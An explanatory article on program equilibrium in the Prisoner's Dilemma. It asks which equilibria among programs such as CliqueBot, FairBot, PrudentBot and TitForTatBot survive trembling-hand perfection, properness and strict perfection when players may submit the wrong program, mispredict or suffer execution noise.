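# Trembling-hand perfection and other error-robustness tests for program equilibrium

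## What are program equilibrium and the trembling hand?

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory for games in which each player submits a computer program to act for them, and each program receives the others' source code before it chooses. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could have done better by submitting a different program against the other's. In such games, players can cooperate stably in situations where ordinary game theory predicts no cooperation.

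Trembling-hand perfection is an older and more general idea than program equilibrium. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed it in 1975 to separate sound equilibria from fragile ones. An equilibrium passes his test if its strategies remain sensible choices when every player has a tiny chance of doing something unintended. In program games, this can happen when someone uploads the wrong file, one program mispredicts another, or noise garbles an output. Even so, no published work seems to fully apply Selten's test to these games.

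### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most work on program equilibrium starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If both begin with 1, the payoffs are these, with the row player's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
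| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T = 3 for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 2 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection, and S = 0 for the sucker's payoff.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these numbers and gave three arguments for defecting. First, defection guarantees at least 1, whereas cooperation may bring 0. Second, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The third and strongest argument is strict dominance. Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so knowing what the other player will do does not help. If both players follow this reasoning without error, they get 1 each, when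 they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

### Program games

The dominance argument depends on holding the opponent's action fixed while comparing a player's own two actions. In a program game, the opponent's action can't be held fixed this way, because each program is an input to the other, and a player who changes programs may change the opponent's action.

Player 1 submits the program p₁ and player 2 submits p₂. The computer runs p₁ on the text of p₂, which gives an action p₁(p₂), and runs p₂ on the text of p₁, which gives p₂(p₁). The players then receive the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs for those two actions. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. This makes it a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the strategies are programs.

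*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the concept its name and this definition, but others had the idea earlier. Howard followed up a suggestion by K. G. Binmore about players who wear their Gödel numbers (in effect, their source code) on their foreheads. As his paper was going to press, Howard learned that Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Ariel Rubinstein presented the idea again in a 1998 book, according to the short history in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022).

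A program that runs forever never chooses an action, so the rules have to cover that case. Tennenholtz used a language without loops, in which every program halts. Oesterheld also allows a program that doesn't halt to be treated as playing some default action, such as defection. In Tennenholtz's model, a player whose program has a syntax error gets a payoff worse than any in the game, and every other player gets a very good one. He then assumes that all programs are syntactically correct.

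### CliqueBot

The early papers all rely on essentially the same program, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls CliqueBot. The program compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects.

If both players submit CliqueBot, each copy finds that the two programs' texts are identical and cooperates, so each player gets 2. If player 1 switches to any other program, player 2's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects. Player 1 then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 2. The same is true for player 2, so neither player gains by switching and the pair is a program equilibrium.

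A program cannot contain its own full text, since it would have to be longer than itself. Howard's program can still recognise a copy of itself because its text has two parts: some instructions, followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text opens with the quoted passage and then repeats it inside quotation marks, and only the program itself has that form. Howard's appendix implements this in 37 lines of BASIC. (Later authors often just assume that programs can read their own source.) Howard also imagined a tournament in which five such programs and five unconditional defectors all play one another once. Each defector scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each self-recogniser scores 2 in each of its four games against its copies and 1 in each of the other five, for a total of 13.

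This depends on the two texts matching exactly. Suppose player 2 types an extra space where the programming language ignores spaces. The texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 2, although both meant to cooperate and a human reader would consider the programs the same. Howard recognized this problem and described a population of types that differ by only a few spaces and cooperate within their own type but not with other types. Differences in wording can cause the same problem. In Daniel Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives the example of one author who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate".

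Howard suggested a partial repair, which is to compare only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest of the two programs could differ. Barasz and colleagues consider a list of approved source codes, but somebody has to decide in advance which programs to list, and a harmless variant that nobody thought of is excluded. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle", and much of the later literature is an attempt to find less brittle ones.

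### Programs that respond to behaviour

CooperateBot cooperates and DefectBot defects, whatever the other program is. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium because no program can earn more than 1 against DefectBot. CooperateBot appears in no equilibrium, because the best reply to it is to defect, and whoever submitted it would then do better by submitting DefectBot.

A conditional cooperator is a program that cooperates only if the other program passes some test. CliqueBot, for example, tests the other program's text. It would be more natural to test what the other program does, most obviously by running it. But as Howard already noticed, if both programs try this, neither ever finishes, because each simulates the other simulating it.

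FairBot instead searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, two FairBots cooperate with each other even if they are written in different programming languages. If the axioms are sound, FairBot is also unexploitable, by which Barasz and colleagues mean that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

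PrudentBot corrects what Barasz and colleagues regard as FairBot's main fault, which is cooperating with CooperateBot when it could defect and get a payoff of 3. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and also, from slightly stronger axioms, that the opponent defects against DefectBot. It cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, which meet both conditions. It defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates with DefectBot. It is debatable whether cooperating with CooperateBot is a fault. Barasz and colleagues defend their view with the example of a cold virus, which blindly cooperates with its host by not mutating into something worse, though nobody feels obliged to cooperate with it in return.

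Epsilon-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld (2018) proposed in *Robust program equilibrium*, cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. The chance of stopping at each level of simulation ends the regress. TitForTatBot cooperates if and only if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. Despite its name, it plays a single game, unlike tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that copies the opponent's previous move. The most similar published program is probably JustBot, from Barasz and colleagues, which cooperates if the opponent provably cooperates with FairBot. Two TitForTatBots cooperate with each other, but they are not in equilibrium, because either player could get a payoff of 3 by switching to a program that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against everything else.

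This table shows how the four simplest of these programs fare against one another. Each cell lists the row program's action, the column program's action, and the row player's payoff. The less obvious entries rely on two theorems by Barasz and colleagues.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C: 2 | C, D: 0 | C, C: 2 | C, D: 0 |
| **DefectBot** | D, C: 3 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 |
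| **FairBot** | C, C: 2 | D, D: 1 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C: 3 | D, D: 1 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |

Two FairBots, two PrudentBots, or one of each form a cooperative equilibrium. Oesterheld has since shown that epsilon-grounded FairBot also achieves mutual cooperation with both, provided PrudentBot is changed slightly to allow for the random cooperation. None of these programs achieves mutual cooperation with CliqueBot.

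Program games have many equilibria, arguably too many. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can yield any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least what the others cannot prevent them from getting. In the running example, that minimum is 1. One equilibrium therefore has player 1 always cooperating and player 2 cooperating half the time, for payoffs of 1 and 2.5. Each program checks that the two texts match, plays its part if they do, and defects otherwise. It would be useful to have a way to tell good equilibria from bad ones, and researchers in this field tend to use the word "robust" for this. But Oesterheld concedes in the interview with Filan that robustness in these papers is an intuition, not a solution concept like Nash equilibrium or trembling-hand equilibrium. He recalls that a game theorist who came to his conference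 poster found the lack of a solution concept strange.

### Selten's trembling hand

Long before anyone submitted programs, game theorists knew that a Nash equilibrium can prescribe irrational behaviour in situations that arise only after someone has departed from it (van Damme, 1991, *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*). *Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements* (Farina, 2021) illustrates this with a game called Guess-the-Ace. Player 1 can either quit or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 1 should quit, in which case player 2 never has to guess, so a Nash equilibrium can include a plan to guess either "ace of spades" or "some other card". But if player 1 makes the offer by mistake, guessing the ace wins player 2 about $19 on average, while guessing some other card wins about $981.

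Selten (1975), *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, addresses this problem by giving every possible mistake a positive probability, so that players must take all of them into account, and then letting those probabilities approach zero.

The formal definition assumes a game with finitely many players and strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's pure strategies (here, to each program). A perturbed game is a copy of the original in which every pure strategy x has a minimum probability m(x) > 0, and players may use only mixed strategies that give each x at least m(x). A player who would like to submit FairBot for certain must still put a little probability, the tremble, on every other program. An equilibrium s of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if there is a sequence of perturbed games, with all the minimum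 probabilities going to zero, and a Nash equilibrium of each, such that these equilibria converge to s. Every finite game has at least one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

An equivalent definition is easier to apply. The equilibrium s is perfect if and only if some sequence of mixed-strategy profiles converges to s and meets two conditions.每 profile in the sequence gives every pure strategy positive probability, and each player's strategy in s is a best reply to the others' strategies at every step, not only in the limit. The two definitions agree because, in an equilibrium of a perturbed game, players give more than the minimum probability only to best replies. A strategy whose probability stays well above zero as the minimums vanish must therefore be a best reply once the minimums are small enough.

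A small example can be built from the table of programs. Suppose that authors may submit only DefectBot or FairBot:

| | DefectBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

There are two Nash equilibria, mutual DefectBot and mutual FairBot. Mutual DefectBot is an equilibrium only because a player who switches to FairBot alone earns the same payoff. If the opponent intends DefectBot but submits FairBot by mistake with probability δ, DefectBot earns 1, while FairBot earns (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 2 = 1 + δ. FairBot therefore earns more for every positive δ, so DefectBot is never a best reply to this trembling opponent and mutual DefectBot is not perfect. If the opponent instead intends FairBot and submits DefectBot with probability δ, FairBot earns 2 − δ and DefectBot earns 1. FairBot remains the best reply for every δ below 1, so mutual FairBot is perfect.

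Mutual DefectBot fails here because DefectBot is weakly dominated. One strategy, possibly mixed, weakly dominates another if it gives at least as high a payoff against everything the opponent might do, and a strictly higher payoff against something. When every opposing strategy has positive probability, the dominating strategy has a strictly higher expected payoff, so the dominated strategy cannot be a best reply. Perfect equilibria therefore never contain weakly dominated strategies, at least in strategic-form games, where each player chooses a strategy once at the start, as players do when they submit programs. Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that this can fail for Selten's version for games with successive moves.

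For two players the converse also holds: in a finite two-player game, the perfect equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. This is because an undominated strategy is always a best reply to some mixture r that gives positive probability to everything the opponent could do. If the opponent's equilibrium strategy is mixed with a very small amount of r, a player's undominated equilibrium strategy is still a best reply, because it is a best reply to both parts of the mixture. The argument fails with three or more players because r may require the opponents' mistakes to be correlated. The theorem applies directly to a program game only if the rules cap the length of programs or fix a list of them, since otherwise there are infinitely many strategies.

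### Stronger tests

Perfection asks for one suitable sequence of mistakes, and it is sometimes too easy to find one. Add CooperateBot to the two-program game. Suppose the opponent means to submit DefectBot but submits CooperateBot with probability a and FairBot with probability b. From the table, DefectBot earns 1 + 2a against this opponent and FairBot earns 1 + a + b. DefectBot is the best reply whenever a is at least as large as b, so mutual DefectBot, which failed with two programs, is perfect with three. The addition of a program that FairBot weakly dominates has rescued it, by giving DefectBot somebody to exploit. (This calculation, like the one for two programs, uses only the table and Selten's definition. It does not come from a published paper.)

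Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, handled such cases by requiring players to make more harmful mistakes much less often than less harmful ones. A profile is κ-proper if it gives every strategy positive probability and if, whenever one strategy earns a player less than another, the worse one has at most κ times the probability of the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of κ-proper profiles as κ goes to zero. Against an opponent who nearly always submits DefectBot, submitting CooperateBot by mistake lowers a player's payoff by about 1, while submitting FairBot lowers it by almost nothing. Accidental CooperateBots must then be far rarer than accidental FairBots, which makes a smaller than b and FairBot the better reply, so mutual DefectBot is not proper. Myerson showed that every game of this type has a proper equilibrium, that all proper equilibria are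 perfect, and that some perfect equilibria are not proper.

Akira Okada's strictly perfect equilibrium, from 1981, does not let us choose which small mistakes to consider. Every sequence of perturbed games with vanishing minimum probabilities must have equilibria that converge to s. Mutual DefectBot fails again, because we can set the minimum probability for FairBot above the minimum for CooperateBot. Mutual FairBot passes. If the opponent intends FairBot but submits CooperateBot with probability a and DefectBot with probability d, FairBot earns 2 − d, CooperateBot earns 2 − 2d and DefectBot earns 1 + 2a, so FairBot is the best reply for any small errors. This result holds only for this list of three programs. If PrudentBot joins the list, it weakly dominates FairBot, since it does equally well against the other programs and earns 3 instead of 2 against CooperateBot. Some games have no strictly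 perfect equilibrium, and Kim (2014), in *Refinements of Perfect Equilibria*, discusses an even more demanding condition, true perfection, which implies strict perfection.

In a strict equilibrium, which differs from the similarly named concept above, any player who changes strategy alone ends up worse off. Equivalently, van Damme (2002) defines it in *Strategic Equilibrium* as an equilibrium that is the unique best reply to itself. Strict equilibria never involve randomisation, and many games have no strict equilibrium. In a finite game, a strict equilibrium passes all the tests above, because a definite loss from switching remains a loss when mistakes are rare enough. Mutual FairBot is not strict, since CooperateBot also earns 2 against FairBot. Mutual CliqueBot is strict, since any other program, even a copy of CliqueBot with one extra space, earns at most 1 against CliqueBot instead of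 2.

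## Where can a mistake enter when programs read each other?

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) treats a program game as two functions applied in turn, one from programs to actions and one from actions to payoffs. Player 1's payoff is therefore u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), where u₁ is player 1's payoff function in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

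An error can enter this formula in three places. The author may submit a program other than p₁, p₁ may get something wrong about p₂, or the action p₁ chooses may not take effect and another may replace it. No published model seems to cover all three, but the definitions are enough to write each as a perturbed game.

### Submission, prediction and execution

Suppose player 2 intends to submit p₂, but with probability δ submits a random program instead, from a distribution m that gives every program a positive probability. Player 1's expected payoff is

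(1 − δ) × U₁(p₁, p₂) + δ × Σ m(q) U₁(p₁, q),

where U₁(p₁, q) is player 1's payoff when p₁ meets q, and the sum runs over all programs q. This is Selten's perturbed game with programs as the pure strategies. The unusual part is that p₁ reads whatever program actually arrives. If player 2 submits DefectBot instead of FairBot, player 1's FairBot defects and earns 1, whereas CooperateBot would have earned 0.

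Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025) describe mistakes of this kind for games with finitely many actions, where a player may play any action by mistake. If the rules don't cap the length of programs, there are infinitely many programs to choose from. The distribution m can still give every program a positive probability. For example, if the programs are listed from shortest to longest, the first can have probability 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. But Selten's guarantee that a perfect equilibrium exists does not automatically extend to a game with infinitely many programs.

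A misprediction happens later, while the program is running. If p₁ predicts p₂'s action and then responds, it responds to the true action with probability 1 − η and to the opposite action with probability η. This can lead to a contradiction when both programs predict. Suppose each program copies the action it predicts, and only player 1's program mispredicts. Player 1's action must then differ from player 2's, while player 2's action must equal player 1's, which is impossible. A coherent model must specify which computation the prediction comes from. Epsilon-grounded FairBot avoids the contradiction because it copies a simulated run of its opponent, which can end differently from the real one, but each nested simulation adds another chance for error.

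Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, offer a more general way to write errors in reading. Each player commits to a code of conduct, which specifies how to respond to signals, and then receives a private signal about the codes that the others chose. With two players, player 1's expected payoff is

Σ π(y | r) × u₁(r₁(y₁), r₂(y₂)),

where r is the pair of codes, y is the pair of signals, and π(y | r) is the probability of those signals given those codes. A player's code affects this payoff twice, because it determines how the player responds and also changes the signals that the other player receives. Tennenholtz's programs are a special case. Block and Levine concentrate on signals that always reveal a deviation and never raise a false alarm. To model misreading, we can give the wrong signals a small probability instead.

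Execution errors occur after both programs have chosen, when noise flips each action independently with probability ν. Tennenholtz allowed for this when he noted that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out their choices. In the running example, a player's expected payoff is 1, minus the probability that this player cooperates, plus twice the probability that the other player does. The programs therefore earn 2 − ν each if both choose to cooperate and 1 + ν each if both choose to defect. If only one chooses to defect, it earns 3 − 3ν and the other earns 3ν.

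### Visible and invisible errors

The effect of a flip depends on whether the other program can predict it. A fault in the hardware, or in the system that pays the players, does not appear in the source code. No program can respond to it, so every pair of programs chooses the same actions as before, and only the payoffs change. Each of the four payoffs above equals 1 − 2ν times the original payoff, plus 3ν. If ν is below 1/2, this rescaling never changes which of two programs earns more, so the program equilibria are the same as without noise. This follows by arithmetic from the running payoffs and is not a published result. Other payoffs may not rescale uniformly, but a small enough ν still preserves every strict preference between outcomes.

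A flip can also be part of the program, as a line that reverses the chosen action with probability ν. Adding the line makes a different program, and anyone who analyses or simulates that program can discover the line. In the formal game, the payoffs for actions stay the same, but authors can submit only programs that contain such a line. Two identical CliqueBots with this line still match, so both choose to cooperate. FairBot can't find a proof that such an opponent cooperates, because the opponent sometimes defects, so FairBot chooses to defect. A program that simulates the opponent once will usually get cooperation as the result.

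In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says it is unclear whether a program should always defect against an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. He thinks such questions help explain why papers in this field rarely formalise robustness. If the other program always cooperates, the 95% cooperator earns 2.05, slightly more than it would by always cooperating. The line of code that sets the 95% rate looks the same whether its author is honestly describing a fault or trying to get away with some defection.

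In an example from *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), Bob's robot asks Alice to invest $100,000. If she agrees and the robot cooperates, she and Bob make $20,000 each, but if it defects, Bob takes her $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot first. If the simulation reveals the action the robot will actually take, there is an equilibrium in which both profit on average. But if it reveals only the robot's probabilities, Bob will be tempted to replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice is unlikely to refuse over a 1% risk. Bob can repeat this reasoning until the rate falls to 100/120, or about 83%, where Alice gains nothing on average by trusting the robot. She then can't recover the cost of simulating it, and the only equilibrium is for her to refuse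 the investment.

A submission error is normally visible to the other program, though not to its author, who has already chosen a program. The error is hidden if the code that runs differs from the code the other program read. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, warn that a player might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. A mismatch can also happen by accident, for example if player 2 shares FairBot but the server runs an old copy of DefectBot. Player 1's FairBot then cooperates and gets 0. If this happens with probability δ, FairBot's expected payoff is 2 − 2δ, compared with 2 − δ if it can read DefectBot before choosing.

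A program that mispredicts its opponent cannot detect the mistake at the time, but its opponent may be able to, depending on the cause. If a bug always produces the same wrong answer, an opponent that simulates the program will reproduce the mistake. When the mistake comes from fresh randomness, the opponent can determine only how often such mistakes happen.

### Misreading identity and misreading behaviour

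Tennenholtz's construction relies on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. This allows two kinds of error. An identity error is a mistake about which program the opponent is, as when a damaged character makes CliqueBot treat an exact copy of itself as a different program. A behaviour error is a mistake about what the opponent will do. It can happen even when a program has a perfect copy of the opponent's code, for example if it stops a simulation too early.

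Either error can occur without the other. If a program mistakes FairBot for PrudentBot but correctly predicts that its opponent will cooperate, the mistake does no harm as long as the program responds only to that prediction. Cooper and colleagues note that simulation-based programs treat any two opponents that act the same in the same way. CliqueBot, however, defects if it mistakes a copy of itself for any other program, no matter how similarly that program would have behaved.

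Some programs need to predict more than one action. PrudentBot, for example, predicts how the opponent will act against PrudentBot itself and how it would act against DefectBot. If the two predictions are independent and each is wrong with probability η, PrudentBot will recognise a suitable partner with probability (1 − η)². When η is 5%, that is about 90%, compared with 95% for a program that needs only the first prediction. TitForTatBot also needs only one prediction, but it is about a hypothetical game between the opponent and CooperateBot. TitForTatBot can lose even when that prediction is correct, as it does to the program that cooperates only with CooperateBot.

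Programs cannot always avoid identity errors by ignoring the text and looking only at behaviour. Filan points out that the two differently worded versions of CliqueBot also behave differently, since each cooperates with its own copies and defects against the other version, so comparing their behaviour would not show that they are equivalent. Oesterheld replies that his later paper with Cooper and Conitzer defines simulation-based programs recursively, partly to deal with this kind of problem.

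There are also two kinds of identity error. A program may mistake a copy of itself for a stranger, which wastes a chance to cooperate, or a stranger for a copy, which may let a defector exploit it. These mistakes can have different probabilities, so a single error rate may not fully describe how well programs recognise each other. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a probability distribution over possible opponents instead of the opponent's code.

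### Why Selten's sequential version does not transfer

Selten considered the strategic form inadequate for games with successive moves and introduced an "agent normal form", in which a separate agent chooses for the player at each decision point. Every action at every decision point then has a small minimum probability. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, we can still expect rational play after an unexpected move if the move was one agent's mistake, but we can't count on it if the move shows that the player chose the wrong strategy for the whole game.

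The same method does not carry over directly to programs. A program contains a response to every program it might read, and the method would treat each response as a separate decision point, checking whether it is optimal while holding the rest of the game fixed. But changing a program's response to one opponent changes its code, and the opponent reads that code.

When two FairBots play each other, player 1 would earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting if player 2's action were fixed. But to defect, player 1 must submit a new program, such as one that defects against FairBot and otherwise acts as FairBot does. Player 2's FairBot finds no proof that the new program cooperates, so it defects and player 1 gets 1.

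A change to CliqueBot's code matters even if it only affects how the program plays against an opponent that never appears. If player 1 edits CliqueBot to cooperate with a program that nobody submits, its text no longer matches that of player 2's CliqueBot, which then defects. In an ordinary sequential game, changing a plan for a situation that doesn't arise doesn't affect the payoffs.

Letting the players choose freely after reading each other's programs would avoid this problem, but both players would then defect in every Nash equilibrium. The texts are already fixed when the players choose, so a player's choice can't affect what the other has read, and the dominance argument applies again. Small errors don't help, because players who must cooperate with at least some minimum probability will cooperate with exactly that probability. It still makes sense to let noise flip a program's response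 to any opponent, as an execution error does, but to decide whether a program is optimal, we have to compare it with other whole programs.

### When rational players simulate each other

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies agents that do choose freely after learning about each other. In the simplest version, two AI agents watch a simulation of themselves playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and then play it for real. The simulated agents have no simulation to watch, so the real agents know they are real and that their choices can't affect what the other has seen. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium outcome. The situation resembles playing the game twice when only the second round counts.

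Cooperation becomes possible again if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. Each simulation has a small chance, say 1%, of failing to run, so the chain eventually ends. No agent can tell whether it is real, but all of them care only about the real payoffs. Suppose that both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent that defects has a 1% chance of being real, in which case it gains 1. Otherwise, the agents watching it see the defection and stop cooperating, so the real agent gets at most 1 instead of 2. With these payoffs, the strategy is therefore stable whenever each simulation has at least a 1/2 chance of running. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for less.

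Program games achieve cooperation by giving each program the others' source code instead of a record of their behaviour. Only the programs' authors are rational players. A program follows its instructions even when a rational player would prefer to do something else, so its commitment to cooperate can be credible.

The 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues has only one player simulate the other. That player can pay to learn the other's action and always makes the best reply to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the best reply is always to defect, so this kind of simulation doesn't produce cooperation. It can also interact with Selten's test in a surprising way, as in this game, where the row player's payoffs come first:

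| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Down and Left form an equilibrium that gives the row player 2. If the row player can simulate the column player for free, simulating also earns 2 against Left, because the best reply to Left is Down. But if the column player plays Right by mistake, simulating earns 1 and Down earns 0. Simulating therefore weakly dominates Down, and the original equilibrium is no longer trembling-hand perfect. In a new equilibrium, the row player simulates, the column player chooses Right, and the row player gets only 1.

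## Which program equilibria survive if a player may submit the wrong program?

Selten's definition applies unchanged to submission errors. The programs are the strategies, and a tremble is submitting the wrong program. Duclaux and colleagues enumerate the equilibria of several small sets of programs but do not examine which ones survive trembles. The answers below come from the definitions and from published match-ups between programs, and they are not published results unless a source is named.

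### Four programs

Suppose players may submit only CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot or PrudentBot, with the payoffs from the table in the first section. Against each of these programs, PrudentBot earns at least as much as any other program. It earns more than FairBot against CooperateBot, more than DefectBot against both FairBot and PrudentBot, and more than CooperateBot against everything except FairBot. PrudentBot therefore weakly dominates the other three programs. When the opponent has some chance of submitting each program, PrudentBot is the only best reply, so mutual PrudentBot is the only perfect equilibrium. Since this is true however likely each mistake is, mutual PrudentBot is also proper and strictly perfect.

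Mutual FairBot fails Selten's test by a very small margin, but any advantage for another program is enough to fail it. If the opponent intends FairBot but submits CooperateBot with probability a, PrudentBot's expected payoff exceeds FairBot's by exactly a. When a is 0.001 and there are no other mistakes, PrudentBot earns 2.001 on average and FairBot earns 2. If we remove CooperateBot from the list, the rows for FairBot and PrudentBot become identical, and mutual FairBot is perfect.

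This result seems to support Barasz and colleagues' preference for PrudentBot, but it assumes that programs can search through proofs of any length. Duclaux and colleagues study versions that search only for proofs of at most k symbols. They call their bounded FairBot DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). To cooperate with DupocBot, a bounded PrudentBot must prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot. DupocBot does so only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and proving that a search of length k fails may take more than k symbols. Whether a proof within k symbols exists is an open problem in logic.

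If it does not fit, the bounded PrudentBot defects against DupocBot and against its own copies, and its row in the table matches DefectBot's. It then no longer dominates FairBot. Mutual FairBot is perfect, and mutual PrudentBot, which now means mutual defection, is also perfect if accidental CooperateBots are common enough. The rest of this section uses the unbounded programs unless otherwise noted.

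### Adding TitForTatBot

PrudentBot's advantage comes from exploiting CooperateBot. TitForTatBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, so it defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot then finds no proof that TitForTatBot cooperates, so it defects too. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so FairBot and TitForTatBot cooperate with each other. Duclaux and colleagues have computer-checked proofs of the same outcomes for the bounded programs.

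| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | TitForTatBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

FairBot's and PrudentBot's payoffs now differ in only two columns. PrudentBot earns 1 more against CooperateBot, and FairBot earns 1 more against TitForTatBot. If the opponent submits CooperateBot with probability a and TitForTatBot with probability b, FairBot's expected payoff minus PrudentBot's is b − a.

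Mutual FairBot and mutual PrudentBot are both perfect. Suppose the opponent intends to submit PrudentBot, but in every thousand submissions accidentally submits CooperateBot twice and TitForTatBot once. PrudentBot then earns 2.001 on average and FairBot earns 2. If the opponent instead accidentally submits TitForTatBot twice and CooperateBot once, PrudentBot earns 1.999 and FairBot still earns 2. Selten's test requires only one suitable sequence of mistakes, so both equilibria pass, each under a sequence that favours it. The other three programs appear in no perfect equilibrium, because FairBot weakly dominates CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, and PrudentBot weakly dominates DefectBot.

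### Why only FairBot is proper

Myerson's test requires costlier mistakes to be much rarer. To show that mutual FairBot passes, we need a pattern of mistakes in which the programs' probabilities follow the same order as their payoffs. Let t be a small number, and let both authors intend FairBot but make mistakes with these probabilities:

| Program submitted | Probability | Payoff against an opponent who makes the same mistakes |
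|---|---|---|
| FairBot | the remainder | 2 − t⁴ |
| TitForTatBot | t | 2 − t³ − t⁴ |
| CooperateBot | t² | 2 − 2t³ − 2t⁴ |
| PrudentBot | t³ | 2 − t + t² − t⁴ |
| DefectBot | t⁴ | 1 + 2t² |

When t is small, the payoffs fall from each row to the next, and each program is at most about t times as likely as the one above it, so Myerson's condition holds with κ slightly larger than t. As t goes to zero, each player's probability of submitting FairBot approaches 1, so mutual FairBot is proper.

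Suppose that both players intend to submit PrudentBot. Against PrudentBot, PrudentBot earns 2, TitForTatBot earns 1, and CooperateBot earns 0, so submitting CooperateBot is a worse mistake than submitting TitForTatBot. Myerson's condition therefore makes accidental CooperateBots much rarer than accidental TitForTatBots. This means that a is smaller than b and FairBot is the better reply, so mutual PrudentBot isn't proper. The same argument rules out equilibria in which either player mixes FairBot with PrudentBot, which leaves mutual FairBot as the only proper equilibrium.

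PrudentBot fails only because of the rule that worse mistakes are less likely. Without that rule, authors could submit CooperateBot by mistake more often than TitForTatBot, and PrudentBot would remain the best reply. A much weaker rule than Myerson's would be enough, since PrudentBot fails even if a is only slightly smaller than b. *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2017) compares several refinements that differ in the trembles they consider, including one in which making mistakes less likely reduces a player's payoff. Any model of this kind favours FairBot here if authors guard more carefully against submitting CooperateBot than against submitting TitForTatBot.

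It isn't obvious that authors do this. CooperateBot is a single instruction, and someone might easily leave it in as a test stub. TitForTatBot is harder to write by accident because it has to work out how the opponent would treat CooperateBot. If short programs are the most common mistakes, PrudentBot has the advantage. Van Damme also describes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's uniformly perfect equilibrium, which assumes that all mistakes are equally likely. In that case a equals b, and the test doesn't separate FairBot from PrudentBot because they earn the same.

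No equilibrium of the five-program game is strictly perfect, because only mutual PrudentBot survives mistakes with a larger than b, and only mutual FairBot survives mistakes with b larger than a.

### Longer lists

Adding a program that cooperates only with the exact text of PrudentBot can reverse the result again. PrudentBot can prove that this program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot and the new program cooperate and earn 2 each. FairBot earns only 1 against the new program. If the opponent submits the new program with probability z, PrudentBot does better than FairBot whenever a + z is larger than b.

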